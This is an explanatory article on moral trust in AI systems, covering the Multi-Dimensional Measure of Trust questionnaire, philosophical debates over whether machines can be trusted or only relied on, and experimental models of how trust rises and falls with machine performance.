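# Moral trust in AI systems: how confidence in machine outputs can exceed what the systems can justify

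## What moral trust in a machine is and how it is measured

Moral trust in an AI system is confidence that the system is ethical and sincere, which lets a person accept its moral answers or conduct. It differs from confidence that the system works well, and people can have either without the other. Researchers in human-robot interaction began to measure the two separately in the late 2010s. The distinction now also applies to chatbots, which answer moral questions as readily as factual ones. People err when they place more or less moral trust in a system than it merits.

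In a hypothetical case, an AI assistant has correctly answered a hundred tax questions for the same user. The user's mother then changes her will in the user's favour and asks her daughter to keep it secret. The user asks the assistant whether she should tell her brother. The assistant says she should, because he can read the will anyway after probate (the legal process that confirms a will), and because secrets of this sort tend to harm families more than the money helps them.

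The user may believe that the answer is accurate, and that wills do become public at probate where she lives. She may believe that the advice is right, and that she ought to tell her brother. She may also believe that the adviser means well and cares about her interests and her brother's. One of these beliefs can easily be true while another is false. An adviser who is exactly right about the law can still recommend an unjustified breach of the mother's confidence. A well-meaning adviser can give terrible advice, and a coin toss can pick the right course without any intention behind it. The hundred tax answers are decent evidence that the assistant is right about probate law, but it is much less clear what they show about whether she ought to tell her brother.

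Reliance is acting on the expectation that something will work as predicted, with no view of its motives or goodness. The user relies on the assistant when she copies its figure into her tax return, much as she would rely on a calculator. If she has come to think it capable and reliable, she has performance trust. She has moral trust if she thinks it ethical and sincere and is ready to accept what it tells her about her brother on that footing. Moral endorsement is the judgement that an output, or the system that gave it, is morally right or good and not merely useful. She could endorse this one piece of advice after thinking it over and still not trust the assistant with the next. (Some philosophers hold that nobody can trust a machine at all, only rely on it, but people may treat machines as trustworthy whether or not the philosophers are right.)

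### The Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust

The psychologist Bertram Malle and his colleague Daniel Ullman built a questionnaire that scores moral trust separately from performance trust, described in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They first guessed that trust has a "capacity" side, which automation researchers had studied, and a moral or personal side, which psychologists had studied between people. They collected 62 words and phrases, such as "skilled" and "honest", from the scientific literature and a thesaurus, and asked participants to place each one on a line between the two sides. To their surprise, a principal components analysis, which groups items whose ratings rise and fall together, gave four groups: Reliable, Capable, Ethical and Sincere. In a second study, participants sorted 32 terms, plus five unrelated fillers, into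 bins with those four names or a bin marked "Other". For the best terms in each bin, 51% to 88% of participants agreed on the placement.

The first version of the questionnaire has sixteen items, four for each dimension. In *MDMT*, Ullman and Malle (2019) have a person rate a robot, a program or another human on each item from 0 ("Not at all") to 7 ("Very"). The moral trust score is the mean of the eight Ethical and Sincere items. Each item also has a "Does Not Fit" option, which the researcher treats as a missing value. Someone who finds it absurd to call a thermostat "principled" can therefore decline to rate it, whereas a forced 0 would look like a finding that the thermostat lacks principles. Malle and Ullman report that people choose this option more often for simpler robots, especially on the moral items. A high moral score may therefore be based on the few items or people left after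 these responses are excluded.

The later version has five dimensions and twenty items, which *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) lists in full.

| Broad factor | First version (16 items) | Later version (20 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Performance trust | Reliable: reliable, predictable, someone you can count on, consistent | Reliable: reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
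| Performance trust | Capable: capable, skilled, competent, meticulous | Competent: competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral trust | Ethical: ethical, respectable, principled, has integrity | Ethical: ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral trust | Sincere: sincere, genuine, candid, authentic | Transparent: transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral trust | (none) | Benevolent: benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

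*Measuring Gains and Losses in Human-Robot Trust* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) is the main published test of the first version. Ullman and Malle recruited 798 adults online and kept 759 after dropping low-quality responses. Each person read a short story about a robot working in an airport, a bar, a nuclear facility or an aeroplane and filled in the questionnaire, then read how the robot's behaviour had changed and filled it in again. The behaviour either improved or worsened on one dimension, which made 32 versions of the study with about 25 people in each.

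In the airport story, the robot picks out suspicious travellers for pat-downs. To lower its reliability, Ullman and Malle had it complete the task 4 times in 10, down from 7. The less ethical robot ignored the airport's procedures, the less sincere one did not give its real reason for choosing a traveller, and the less capable one acted only when a supervisor prompted it.

All four scores moved in the expected direction, but the performance scores moved more. Whether the news was good or bad accounted for 43% of the variation in the Reliable score and 39% in the Capable score, against 17% in each of the two moral scores. The scores also responded to other kinds of news than their own. Reliable and Capable rose and fell together, and so did Ethical and Sincere. Ullman and Malle analysed the changes in all sixteen items and found two factors, one for the eight performance items and one for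 the eight moral items. They concluded that the results best supported two broad dimensions of trust.

They called this only partial support for a multidimensional view, since the two factors still behaved similarly. The evidence against four dimensions is also limited, because the changes meant to affect capability and sincerity explained at most 3% of the variation in any score. The study could therefore hardly have shown that those dimensions are separate. The moral factor also calls for some caution, because the ethical robot in the airport story is the one that follows procedure. That is only a small part of ethics, and in a badly run airport following procedure might not be ethical at all.

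Malle and Ullman added benevolence because research on trust between people had long treated it as a separate matter. Ullman asked 92 people to sort 41 trust-related terms into as many unlabelled bins as they liked, from two to six. Although fewer bins meant less work, 74% used four or more. When they named their bins afterwards, the most common names were "Moral", "Competent", "Honest", "Dependable" and "Caring". People therefore seem to have five ideas of trustworthiness, but it is less clear that they use all five when they judge a particular robot. Malle and Ullman acknowledge that the subscales correlate strongly, often above 0.5, and that analyses of ratings typically yield two factors. In support of separate subscales, they cite a final study in Ullman's dissertation, in which information about an agent's kindness changed the Benevolent score more than the others.

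The split between performance trust and moral trust is the one that matters for this subject, and the evidence for it is reasonable but not strong. Most of it comes from people reading about robots, and *Towards a Participatory and Social Justice-Oriented Measure of Human-Robot Trust* (2024) objects that a scale validated this way may not work reliably when people deal with an actual robot. One small laboratory experiment, reported in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), gives some reassurance. A robot deliberately violated participants' trust, and their moral trust fell significantly while their performance trust did not change significantly. However, only fourteen people's data were usable, and the performance result was close to the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07), so the contrast is suggestive at best.

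Documentation is another problem. The *Multidimensional Measure of Trust (MDMT)* entry in the HRI Scale Database, a catalogue of questionnaires for robot research, lists the first version as meeting 62% of the items on a checklist of good practice. It lists the five-dimension version as meeting 23%, and notes that much of the information is in Ullman's dissertation.

The items are also English words, and translations of "trust" differ in meaning from one language to another. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, point out that the Yoruba word translators use, *gbekele*, means something like dependability, while the Tswana word *tshepa* means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. *Gbekele* is closer to performance trust and *tshepa* to moral trust. A translated survey could therefore measure one kind of trust more than the other, depending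 on the language.

### Deserving trust, seeming to, and being trusted

A score on this questionnaire records how trustworthy a system seems to the person rating it. Whether the system deserves that rating is a separate matter, and so is what the person does next. Everett, Claessens and colleagues (2026), in *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence*, a review of the psychological research, distinguish four levels:

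- Actual trustworthiness is a matter of the characteristics that make a system worthy of trust.
- Perceived trustworthiness is people's impression that the system has those characteristics.
- The attitude of trust is a willingness to rely on the system when the outcome is uncertain.
- Trusting behaviour is what people then do, such as following advice or handing over a task.

In the classic model, each level leads to the next. Everett and colleagues describe this as "far from a rule", and in the case of the will, any level can fail to lead to the next.

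An AI system can be trustworthy without seeming so. For example, an assistant may give careful moral advice, but a user may not recognize this, perhaps because she has read that chatbots make things up. Everett and colleagues stress that engineers can build a safe and reliable system but cannot program trust into it, because people infer trustworthiness from the cues they notice. Even showing people how a system reaches its outputs has had mixed effects on trust.

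Alternatively, she may judge the assistant competent and honest and still be unwilling to depend on it. People vary in their general readiness to trust, and their ratings of an AI system's ability do not correlate perfectly with how much they say they trust it. Or she may be willing to depend on it, tell a friend so, and then ring her aunt instead because the stakes feel too high. Everett and colleagues cite a good deal of research in which people say they trust a system but do not use it.

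Later levels can also occur without the earlier ones. People can have an excellent impression of a system with little merit, and they sometimes revise a moral judgement on the advice of an AI they say they do not trust.

How much trust the assistant merits depends partly on where its moral answers come from. A language model first learns to predict the next fragment of text in a vast body of writing, which includes moral opinion from sources such as advice columns, sermons, court judgments and family quarrels on internet forums. At this stage the model can continue a moral question in any of the ways people have. Its developers then train it to make preferred kinds of answer more likely. In one method, people compare pairs of answers and pick the better one. In another, a model grades answers against principles the developers have written. The advice about the brother therefore reflects what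 people have written about such secrets, adjusted towards the raters' preferences or the written principles. There is no agreed code for checking that advice, as there is for a tax answer. If raters prefer a smooth bad answer to a halting good one, the model learns to give smooth answers even when they are bad.

### How many people use chatbots, and how far they trust them

OpenAI said ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users in December 2026, up from 900 million in February, according to DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*, a Chinese report drawing on Bloomberg. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults conducted in February, found that about half used chatbots and about a quarter used them daily. *Americans are increasingly using AI bots* (Guskin and Schreier, 2026) gives the exact share of users as 49%,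 up from 33% in 2024, though Pew changed its question in between, which may explain some of the rise. The most common use was searching for information. One in ten adults said they used chatbots for emotional support, which is probably the closest category to a question about a brother and a will.

Everett and colleagues warn policymakers that such wide use of AI does not show equally wide trust. They cite a global survey of 48,340 people in which almost half said they were willing to trust AI overall. Respondents trusted AI for healthcare more than generative AI, which includes chatbots. In one review that Everett and colleagues cite, national averages for trust ranged from 47 out of 100 in Spain to 80 in Malaysia, although people in different countries also tend to answer surveys differently. For news, The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots, but trust remains low* reports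 that 44% of active users in the Reuters Institute's 2026 survey trust what AI generates.

Someone who tells a pollster that she trusts AI may mean that it is usually right or that it would not mislead her, and the poll result doesn't distinguish between the two. Pew came closer to measuring moral trust when it asked about companies, and found that about six in ten American adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly. But that is a judgement about firms, and a person who holds it can still believe what an AI assistant tells her about her brother.

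## Reliance, trust and moral endorsement

A person may be disappointed when something she relies on fails, but when someone she trusts fails her, she may also feel betrayed. Most philosophers who write about trust start from this difference, and some conclude that nobody can properly trust a machine, however well it works.

The standard example of reliance without trust comes from Annette Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which began much of the modern debate. According to legend, Immanuel Kant took his daily walk through Königsberg so punctually that his neighbours could tell the time by him. If he had slept in one day, they might have been annoyed at being late, but he would not have betrayed them. Viehoff (2023) notes in *Making Trust Safe for AI?* that philosophers have used the case ever since to show that we can rely on people without trusting them.

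Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, contrasts two cases. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do so again next week. A man with a chronic illness goes to the doctor who has treated him for fifteen years, confident that she will ease his pain. Both rely on another person's behaviour, but only the patient trusts that person. Most philosophers agree that trust is reliance plus something more, though they disagree about what else it involves.

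Baier argued that trust differs from reliance because it depends on the other person's goodwill. A patient who trusts his doctor counts on her goodwill towards him, and not merely on her dependable habits or her fear of a lawsuit. Karen Jones (1996) added that people who trust someone expect her to respond to the thought that they are counting on her. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, retells Nancy Potter's example of a sexist employer who treats the women on his staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him for as long as the fear lasts, but they have no reason to trust him because he lacks goodwill towards them.

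Relying on someone's goodwill does not seem to be enough for trust, however. A confidence trickster relies on his victim's goodwill when he asks her for money, yet it would be odd to say that he trusts her. Ferrario (2025) cites Richard Holton's example in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* as evidence that no single added condition distinguishes trust from reliance in every case.

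Russell Hardin (2002) proposed that when we trust someone, we believe they take our interests into account because those interests are ours. He applied this to machines, writing, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton", even one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he might come to rely on it heavily.

Katherine Hawley (2014) explained trust in terms of commitments instead of motives. In the case of the will, the mother trusts her daughter to keep the secret if she thinks her daughter has committed herself to keeping it and relies on her to do so. She distrusts her daughter if she thinks her daughter has made that commitment but will not rely on it. If the daughter never agreed to anything, the mother neither trusts nor distrusts her to keep the secret. Hawley's account has the advantage of explaining distrust, which is more than the absence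 of trust.

Even between people, trust need not involve moral endorsement. A bank robber may trust the getaway driver to wait outside because the driver gave his word, without thinking that the driver is good or that waiting is right. Accounts that base trust on goodwill come closer to moral endorsement, but a person can have goodwill towards a friend and ill will towards everyone else. This matters to the user with the will, because an adviser devoted to her interests might be unfair to her brother.

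### Ryan's argument against trusting AI

In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI", which asked for both the technology and the people behind it to be trustworthy. Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher in the group, called the guiding idea "conceptual nonsense". On this view, calling an AI system either trustworthy or untrustworthy is a category mistake. *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI* (Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues, 2023) compares the supposed mistake to ascribing colours to numbers, but rejects the charge.

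Ryan's version of the argument is among the most detailed. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever trusts someone to do something is confident that he will do it, believes him competent, and is vulnerable if he does not.
2. Whoever trusts is open to betrayal, and not only to disappointment.
3. Whoever trusts expects the other to act from goodwill towards her, or from a commitment to her for which he can answer.
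4. AI systems cannot feel anything, so they have no goodwill and do not care that someone is counting on them.
5. AI systems cannot bear moral responsibility for what they do.
6. Someone who expects only good performance, whatever the motive, is relying and not trusting.
7. Therefore people can rely on AI systems but cannot trust them.

Premise 1 raises few problems. Ryan accepts that AI can meet all three conditions, since passengers in a self-driving car may be confident in it, may think it competent and are certainly vulnerable to it. Chen (2021), in *Trust and Trust-Engineering in Artificial Intelligence Research*, argues that as people build AI systems into more of their plans, it becomes less plausible that they merely rely on these systems. But vulnerability alone does not amount to trust. Chen concedes that people are vulnerable to tornadoes and do not resent them.

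Premise 2 looks right for serious cases. Ryan borrows such a case from Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur that refuses to run a red light while his wife urgently needs a hospital. Tavani says he would feel let down but could not fairly accuse the robot of betrayal, because its code left it no choice. Viehoff replies that even trust between people does not always end in betrayal. A lecturer who trusted a student to turn up for an office hour is only slightly annoyed when the student does not. Conversely, a violinist whose bow fails during a concert feels something stronger than disappointment. Viehoff suggests that all broken trust involves surprise, the sudden reversal of a settled expectation. This explains the violinist's shock, but not the resentment people feel when a friend lets them down, since the violinist is surprised without thinking that the bow has wronged her.

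Premise 3 is more doubtful. Ferrario points out that people often trust a colleague at work for their competence, with little regard for feelings or morals. Ryan could reply that what matters is the colleague's professional commitment. That reply works for professionals such as accountants, but it wouldn't persuade someone who thinks that climbers trust their ropes, which have no commitments.

In defence of premise 4, Ryan allows that programmers might give a system motivational states, but says that nothing would matter to a system that could not consciously feel anything. Chen answers that AI systems have "derived intentionality", which means that their states get their meaning from the people who design and use them. This seems too weak to help, because a shopping list also gets its meaning from people and has no goodwill towards the shopper. A better objection is that Ryan claims too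 much. Chen describes a more cautious sceptic who suspends judgement because questions about consciousness and will in AI systems remain open. That sceptic would conclude that nobody has adequate grounds for trusting AI, which is weaker than saying that nobody can trust it. Ryan also limited the argument to "narrow" AI built for specific tasks. A chatbot that discusses both tax law and family secrets is hardly narrow, although its breadth does not show that it feels anything.

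Premise 5 has more support. Hatherley observes that if a diagnostic system misses a disease and the patient dies, people look for someone to blame among the designers, the supervising clinician and the hospital, and that blaming the software would be misguided. Andreas Matthias has argued that systems that learn can act in ways nobody controls well enough to be held responsible for. Ryan thinks companies should take responsibility anyway, as carmakers have begun to do for self-driving cars. Even if Matthias were right and no human could fairly be blamed, that would not make it fair to blame the machine.

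The argument depends mostly on premise 6, which Ryan supports with the example of the sexist employer. If trust were only a prediction based on past behaviour, the women on his staff would trust him, and that seems wrong. The example gives anyone who shares this intuition a good reason to accept the premise. But Zanotti and colleagues point out that philosophers disagree about what trust means and which relationships count as trust, so the dispute quickly becomes a clash of intuitions. The conclusion follows from the premises, but someone who says she trusts her rope already rejects premises 3 and 6.

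The conclusion is also ambiguous. Ryan says that AI lacks the capacity to be trusted, but also describes people's apparent trust in AI as "misplaced trust". Misplaced trust is still a kind of trust, so people can have it. The argument supports, at most, the claim that AI systems do not merit this kind of trust.

### Accounts on which people can trust AI

Viehoff calls theories such as Baier's and Hawley's "agent-centred", because on these theories only something with advanced capacities for agency can be a proper object of trust or distrust. Viehoff sets them against three rivals:

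- Philip Nickel holds that to trust something is to give it discretion over a matter of value, expecting that it will and should serve its purpose. A doctor can trust a diagnostic tool in this sense, although she blames its designers if it fails.
- Andrea Ferrario and two co-authors (2020) held that simple trust is the willingness to rely on something without seeking further information about whether it can do the job.
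- C. Thi Nguyen holds that to trust something is to rely on it with an "unquestioning attitude", without stopping to ask whether it will come through. On this view people can trust a rope, or the ground under their feet.

These disagreements are about more than terminology. On Nguyen's view, Kant's neighbours trusted him once they stopped wondering whether he would appear, whereas Baier used the same case to argue that they did not.

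Viehoff doubts that intuitions can settle the matter and asks instead which concept of trust it would be better to have. A good concept should distinguish trust from reliance, help explain why people cooperate, fit the emotions that follow when trust fails, and make sense of distrust. Viehoff finds that neither agent-centred accounts nor their rivals are clearly better, and that either concept would do if everyone knew which one they were using. Agent-centred accounts explain more about why people live up to the trust others place in them, while the rival accounts explain more about the practical difference between using a tool warily and no longer thinking about it.

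Viehoff takes up Ryan's main worry, that someone may learn to call AI "trustworthy" in a thin sense but keep the associations of the richer one, and so credit the system with care for her and forget the company that built it. Viehoff accepts that this could happen, but argues that critics had overlooked a consequence of their view. If trust does not apply to AI, neither does distrust, and people can only decline to rely on it. Those who are more or less forced to use a powerful company's technology may need a stronger word. Viehoff adds that saying "I don't trust this system" can put pressure on designers, because it shows them that users hold the product to a standard.

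This is a good reason to let people use the word "trust" for machines, but a weaker reason to think that machines merit trust, since it concerns the benefits of talking that way. A critic of the rivals can also keep most of the benefit by distrusting the company. Viehoff admits that whether the good effects outweigh the bad is partly an empirical question, and leans towards a moderate view like Nickel's.

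Zanotti and colleagues instead treat trust in AI as a separate kind of trust. As with trust between people, the trusted party must be reliable, reliability alone is not enough, and the person who trusts is vulnerable in a risky situation. But beyond reliability, AI needs features such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy, rather than goodwill. Their example is software that detects skin cancer. Such systems have matched or beaten doctors in tests, yet some have performed significantly worse on dark skin, and it is often impossible to reconstruct how such software reached a diagnosis.

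A defender of plain reliability could reply that software that fails on dark skin is simply unreliable for those patients, and that its makers should publish its accuracy for each group. That seems right, but it does not cover respect for autonomy, which a system could lack while being accurate for everyone. Donati, in *Trust, Trustworthiness and the Moral Dimension in human-AI Interactions*, also looks for a middle position between dismissing trust in AI entirely and applying "genuine" trust to it. Donati holds that dealings with artificial agents are morally more complex than reliance on inanimate objects.

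Ferrario (2025) treats trust as a property that reliance has to a greater or lesser degree, rather than as reliance plus an extra ingredient. On this account, trust is higher when a person spends less effort on checking. In Ferrario's example, Bob, a lung specialist, uses an AI system to read X-rays for signs of COVID-19. He follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong, so his reliance is appropriate. But before each decision he reads the technical documentation, compares it with the latest research and interrupts colleagues for second opinions. His colleagues do just as well with much less checking, so they trust the system more than he does.

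This definition gives researchers something they can measure without making assumptions about machine feelings. It also deliberately separates trust from goodwill and moral attributes. A user who tells her brother about the will as soon as the assistant advises it trusts the assistant highly in Ferrario's sense, whether or not she has any view of its ethics. The moral items on the trust questionnaire would measure only her view of its ethics.

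### Trust in the makers and operators

Ryan accepts that people who say they trust an AI system may really trust the people behind it. Someone who buys through eBay relies on the website to work, but trusts the company and its staff to deal with fraud. Likewise, a passenger who gets poor service on a flight can resent the airline, and Ryan sees no reason to think the airline's software has also wronged her.

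*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a similar "derived" trust, which a person places in a system because she trusts its developers or the experts who tested it. These people may not deserve her trust. Blanco (2025), in *Trusting as a Moral Act*, treats AI systems as tools within a social arrangement and argues that their trustworthiness depends partly on how the people behind them represent what they can do. On this view, a company that marketed a tax assistant as a wise friend would make it less trustworthy, even if the software stayed the same.

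This view assigns responsibility to someone who can bear it, but it is harder to apply to a particular piece of moral advice. An airline knows quite precisely what the pilots it trains must do, whereas nobody at the company that made an AI assistant considered whether a particular user should break her mother's confidence. The user might reasonably trust the developers to have tested the system and to have meant no harm, but their good intentions don't guarantee that a given answer is good. If she doesn't trust the company at all, she may still feel that the assistant itself is kind, and the view would have to explain that feeling as a mistake about where her trust is directed.

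### Dorsch and Deroy on reliability

If moral trust in a machine is misplaced, people still need a way to decide when to accept its outputs. In *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, Dorsch and Deroy (2024) argue that information about reliability is enough. They hold that a trustworthy agent does the right thing for the right reasons, which requires feeling or understanding moral norms, not merely following rules. They think present AI neither feels nor understands such norms, and they argue that even if it did, this would not help people decide when to accept its outputs.

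Their test case is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which US child welfare workers use when someone reports suspected mistreatment. The tool combines hundreds of items of data into a score out of 20, meant to predict whether child welfare services will be involved with the family in the long run. An investigation is mandatory if the score is above a certain threshold; otherwise, a human screener decides whether to investigate. The score can mislead, for example when separated parents repeatedly report each other during a custody dispute, because each new report raises the score.

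The screener needs to know when to follow the score and when to depart from it. Dorsch and Deroy imagine replacing the software with a perfect moral agent. The agent's goodness would not tell her whether a particular score was accurate, because accuracy depends on knowing which factors predict harm to children. It also would not help her to learn that the system gave a family 15 out of 20 out of fear rather than sadness. An amoral system with good statistics would serve her better, particularly if it also reported how reliable each score was. A score of 18 given with 80% confidence calls for a different response from one given with 20% confidence. The system could also explain its scores, for instance by reporting that its confidence would have been much lower without a parent's recent drug charge.

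One measure they recommend is the F1 score, which combines two quantities. Precision is the share of the system's positive findings that are correct, and recall is the share of the true cases that it finds. The formula is

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Suppose a tool flags 100 families, 80 of them correctly, and misses another 80 it should have flagged. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 80/160 = 0.5, and its F1 score is about 0.62. The F1 score describes the tool's record over a whole set of cases, so it is the same for every family, although Dorsch and Deroy treat it as a measure of the system's confidence. To tell a dependable score from a doubtful one, a screener needs a probability for each case. Dorsch and Deroy note that some common methods, including the one behind the Allegheny tool, can supply this, and they cite experiments in which such figures helped people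 decide when to rely on an AI system.

The argument is persuasive for the screener. The best objection to extending it to moral advice is that Dorsch and Deroy themselves confine the claim that reliability is enough to systems trained on data with a "ground truth", a known correct answer against which developers can check the output. Moral advice has no such answer, so nobody can calculate how often the assistant is right. Ferrario points out that the correct answer is usually missing at the moment of decision in medicine too, since doctors would otherwise not need the AI. But a later test may show whether the patient had COVID-19, whereas the user may tell her brother, see what happens over the next twenty years and still not know whether she should have told him.

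Dorsch and Deroy's account of what trust is for makes the difficulty worse. They imagine someone who lets her partner cut her hair, although he has never cut hair before. Her trust that he is a good person, who will take care not to hurt or embarrass her, makes up for his missing reliability record. They say this situation does not arise with the systems they discuss, because developers have always trained and tested them for the task. Using a system without the required training, they add, would be bad engineering and a breach of ethical codes. But people ask chatbots about whatever is on their minds. A user with a moral question has no reliability score to consult and, if Dorsch and Deroy are right about machines, no good character to trust.

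They could reply that she should then neither trust the assistant nor rely on it for the moral part of the question. This reply is consistent and may well be right, but it means that communicating reliability is enough only where the system is reliable. For moral advice, their argument gives a reason for caution but does not provide a substitute for moral trust.

### What ordinary usage can settle

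Everett and colleagues report a 2026 preprint by Ethan Landes, Scott Claessens and Jim Everett, *Trust in AI is not a conceptual confusion*. Its participants found "I trust the AI" a natural and sensible thing to say, although some philosophers call the sentence nonsense. The participants did not think the same of "I trust the moon", or of a sentence about trusting the number five. Everett and colleagues take this to suggest that people think of AI as something that can have good intentions and be trusted, like other social agents.

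The finding counts against the claim that "I trust the AI" is meaningless to ordinary speakers. If it were like "the number five is green", people should have found the two sentences equally strange. The finding also counts against Hatherley's comparison between trusting an AI and trusting the sun to rise, at least as a description of how people talk, because they seem to put AI in a different class from the sun and moon.

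It is less clear what that class is. *Contextual Trust* (2023) points out that we naturally say we trust ropes to hold our weight, and concludes that the concept of trust includes objects. Zanotti and colleagues note that people use "trust" and "rely on" more or less interchangeably in everyday speech, so a person can trust her bathroom scale and rely on her cardiologist. Participants might therefore have accepted "I trust the AI" in the same sense as "I trust my brakes". The moon is a poor test of this because hardly anyone uses it to get a job done. A comparison with brakes or a calculator would show more clearly whether people trust AI the way they trust other people.

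Everyday talk of trusting a system does not show that the system is an appropriate object of trust, as *Data over dialogue* (2025) points out about medical AI. Such talk is good evidence of what people mean and how they think of these systems, but it does not establish whether an assistant has any intentions towards the user. If people speak of trust because they think the assistant has good intentions, that belief could be false.

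### What a good record leaves open

On all of these accounts, the assistant's hundred correct tax answers are not enough to justify the user's moral trust in it, though the accounts differ about what else she would need to know.

| Account | What trust involves beyond expecting good performance | What the tax answers leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Baier and Jones | Expecting goodwill | Whether the assistant cares about her at all |
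| Hardin | Believing that the other takes one's interests into account because they are one's own | Whether it gives her interests any weight for her sake |
| Hawley | Believing that the other has a commitment and will meet it | Whether it has any commitment to her |
| Nguyen | No longer questioning | Whether she should stop questioning it about her family |
| Zanotti and colleagues | Fairness, transparency and respect for autonomy | Whether its advice is fair to her brother and leaves the choice to her |
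| Ferrario | Relying with little checking | Whether its moral advice needs more checking than its tax advice |
| Trust in the makers | Trusting the people behind the system | What the company wanted the assistant to do |

An observation favours one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under the first. A well-meaning assistant with a good grasp of tax law would probably answer a hundred tax questions correctly, but so would an indifferent assistant with the same grasp. If the chance is 90% in both cases, the correct answers give the user no reason to think the assistant is well-meaning rather than indifferent. They do rule out crude malice, such as sabotaging every tax return, but not carelessness about people.

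Among people, reliability can count against trust. Dorsch and Deroy write that someone can be a competent liar, and that if we know a cousin is both reliable and immoral, her reliability may be a reason not to trust her.

Endorsing the advice is a further step, and the tax record supports it only in part. It is some evidence for the assistant's point about probate, but much weaker evidence for its generalisation about secrets and families, which may not hold for hers. Even if both points are true, she still has to weigh them against her mother's request. (Whether she may skip the weighing and simply take the assistant's word is a separate question, and it arises even with a reliable moral adviser.)

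## How trust rises and falls with performance

A hundred correct tax answers will probably affect the user's trust in her assistant, whether or not they justify it. Since the early 1990s, researchers have studied how trust changes by having people work with a machine for many rounds and rate their trust along the way. Nearly all of this work concerns performance trust, but it bears on moral trust because it shows that trust depends heavily on whether people find out when the machine was wrong. With moral advice, they rarely do.

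### Three regularities in studies of automation

Studies of automation have found that trust carries over from one moment to the next, so someone who trusted a machine in the last round will probably trust it in this one. They have also found that failures change trust more than successes do, and that trust settles at a fairly steady level with repeated use of the same machine.

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes an influential 1992 experiment in which Lee and Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurization plant. Participants could operate each of the plant's two pumps and its heater themselves or leave it on automatic control. They completed 10 training trials and 50 experimental ones over three days, and rated their trust after each. On trials 26 and 40, a pump responded wrongly. Trust rose slightly while the pump worked and dropped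 sharply after each fault. Lee and Moray predicted trust on each trial from the person's trust on the previous trial, the plant's output and whether a fault had occurred. In 2012, Manzey and colleagues found a similar drop when an automated system failed once or twice after working 20 times.

Failures were rare in both experiments, so people may have been reacting to how unexpected they were. Yang and colleagues made failures more common. They showed 75 adults 150 pictures, then tested them on 40 pairs, each containing one picture they had already seen. For each pair, participants tried to pick the familiar picture, saw an automated aid's suggestion, made a final choice and learned whether that choice was right. They then rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group. A correct suggestion raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points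 on average, and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7 to 5.0.

So failures still had the larger effect, but this is partly because they were less frequent than successes. If an aid is right four times in five and trust in it has settled, each failure must lower trust about four times as much as each success raises it. If failures lowered it by less, trust would keep rising. A bigger drop after a failure therefore doesn't by itself show that people judge machines harshly.

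The size of each change also depended on the participant's own answers. A right suggestion raised trust by 1.9 points when it corrected her mistake, but by only 1.2 when she had already chosen the right picture. A wrong suggestion lowered trust by 5.0 points when it led her to abandon a right answer, and by 3.7 when she ignored it. Yang and colleagues call the second difference outcome bias, because the aid made the same error both times and people forgave the error more readily when it did no harm.

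In *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, Guo and Yang (2020) reanalysed an earlier experiment with simulated drones. Participants steered four drones with a joystick while checking their camera images for threats, helped by an automatic detector that was right 70% to 90% of the time. They rated their trust after each of 100 trials. Most people's ratings moved around at the start and then levelled off.

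*Clustering Human Trust Dynamics for Customized Real-time Prediction* (Liu, Akash et al., 2021) reports a similar pattern in an online study of a simulated self-driving car. In one version, the car drove through ten intersections and braked late and hard at the sixth and the tenth. Average trust began at about 77 out of 100, rose until the fifth intersection and fell at the sixth. It then recovered more slowly than it had first risen, and it fell less after the second failure than after the first. These averages combine two groups. "Confident" participants started with more trust and lost it more slowly, while some of the "skeptical" participants kept low trust throughout, even when the car drove well.

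### Guo and Yang's model

Guo and Yang built a formula that reproduces all three regularities. Trust after the *i*-th task, written tᵢ, lies between 0 (no trust) and 1 (complete trust). It follows a Beta distribution, which is a curve showing how probable each value between 0 and 1 is:

tᵢ ~ Beta(αᵢ, βᵢ)

Here αᵢ represents the person's accumulated good experience with the machine and βᵢ the bad. The model's prediction, t̂ᵢ, is the mean of the distribution:

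t̂ᵢ = αᵢ / (αᵢ + βᵢ)

Each task adds to one of the two numbers. The machine's performance on task i, written pᵢ, is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

- If pᵢ = 1, then αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ + wˢ and βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁.
- If pᵢ = 0, then αᵢ = αᵢ₋₁ and βᵢ = βᵢ₋₁ + wᶠ.

The weights wˢ and wᶠ are how much a success and a failure count. The starting values α₀ and β₀ describe the person's trust before she sees the machine do anything. All four numbers vary from person to person, and Guo and Yang estimate them from people's ratings.

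As a simplified example of the formula, suppose a person starts at α = β = 2, and that a success adds 1 to α while a failure adds 3 to β.

| Experience so far | α | β | Predicted trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| 20 successes | 22 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 20 successes, then 1 failure | 22 | 5 | 0.81 |
| 200 successes | 202 | 2 | 0.99 |
| 200 successes, then 1 failure | 202 | 5 | 0.98 |

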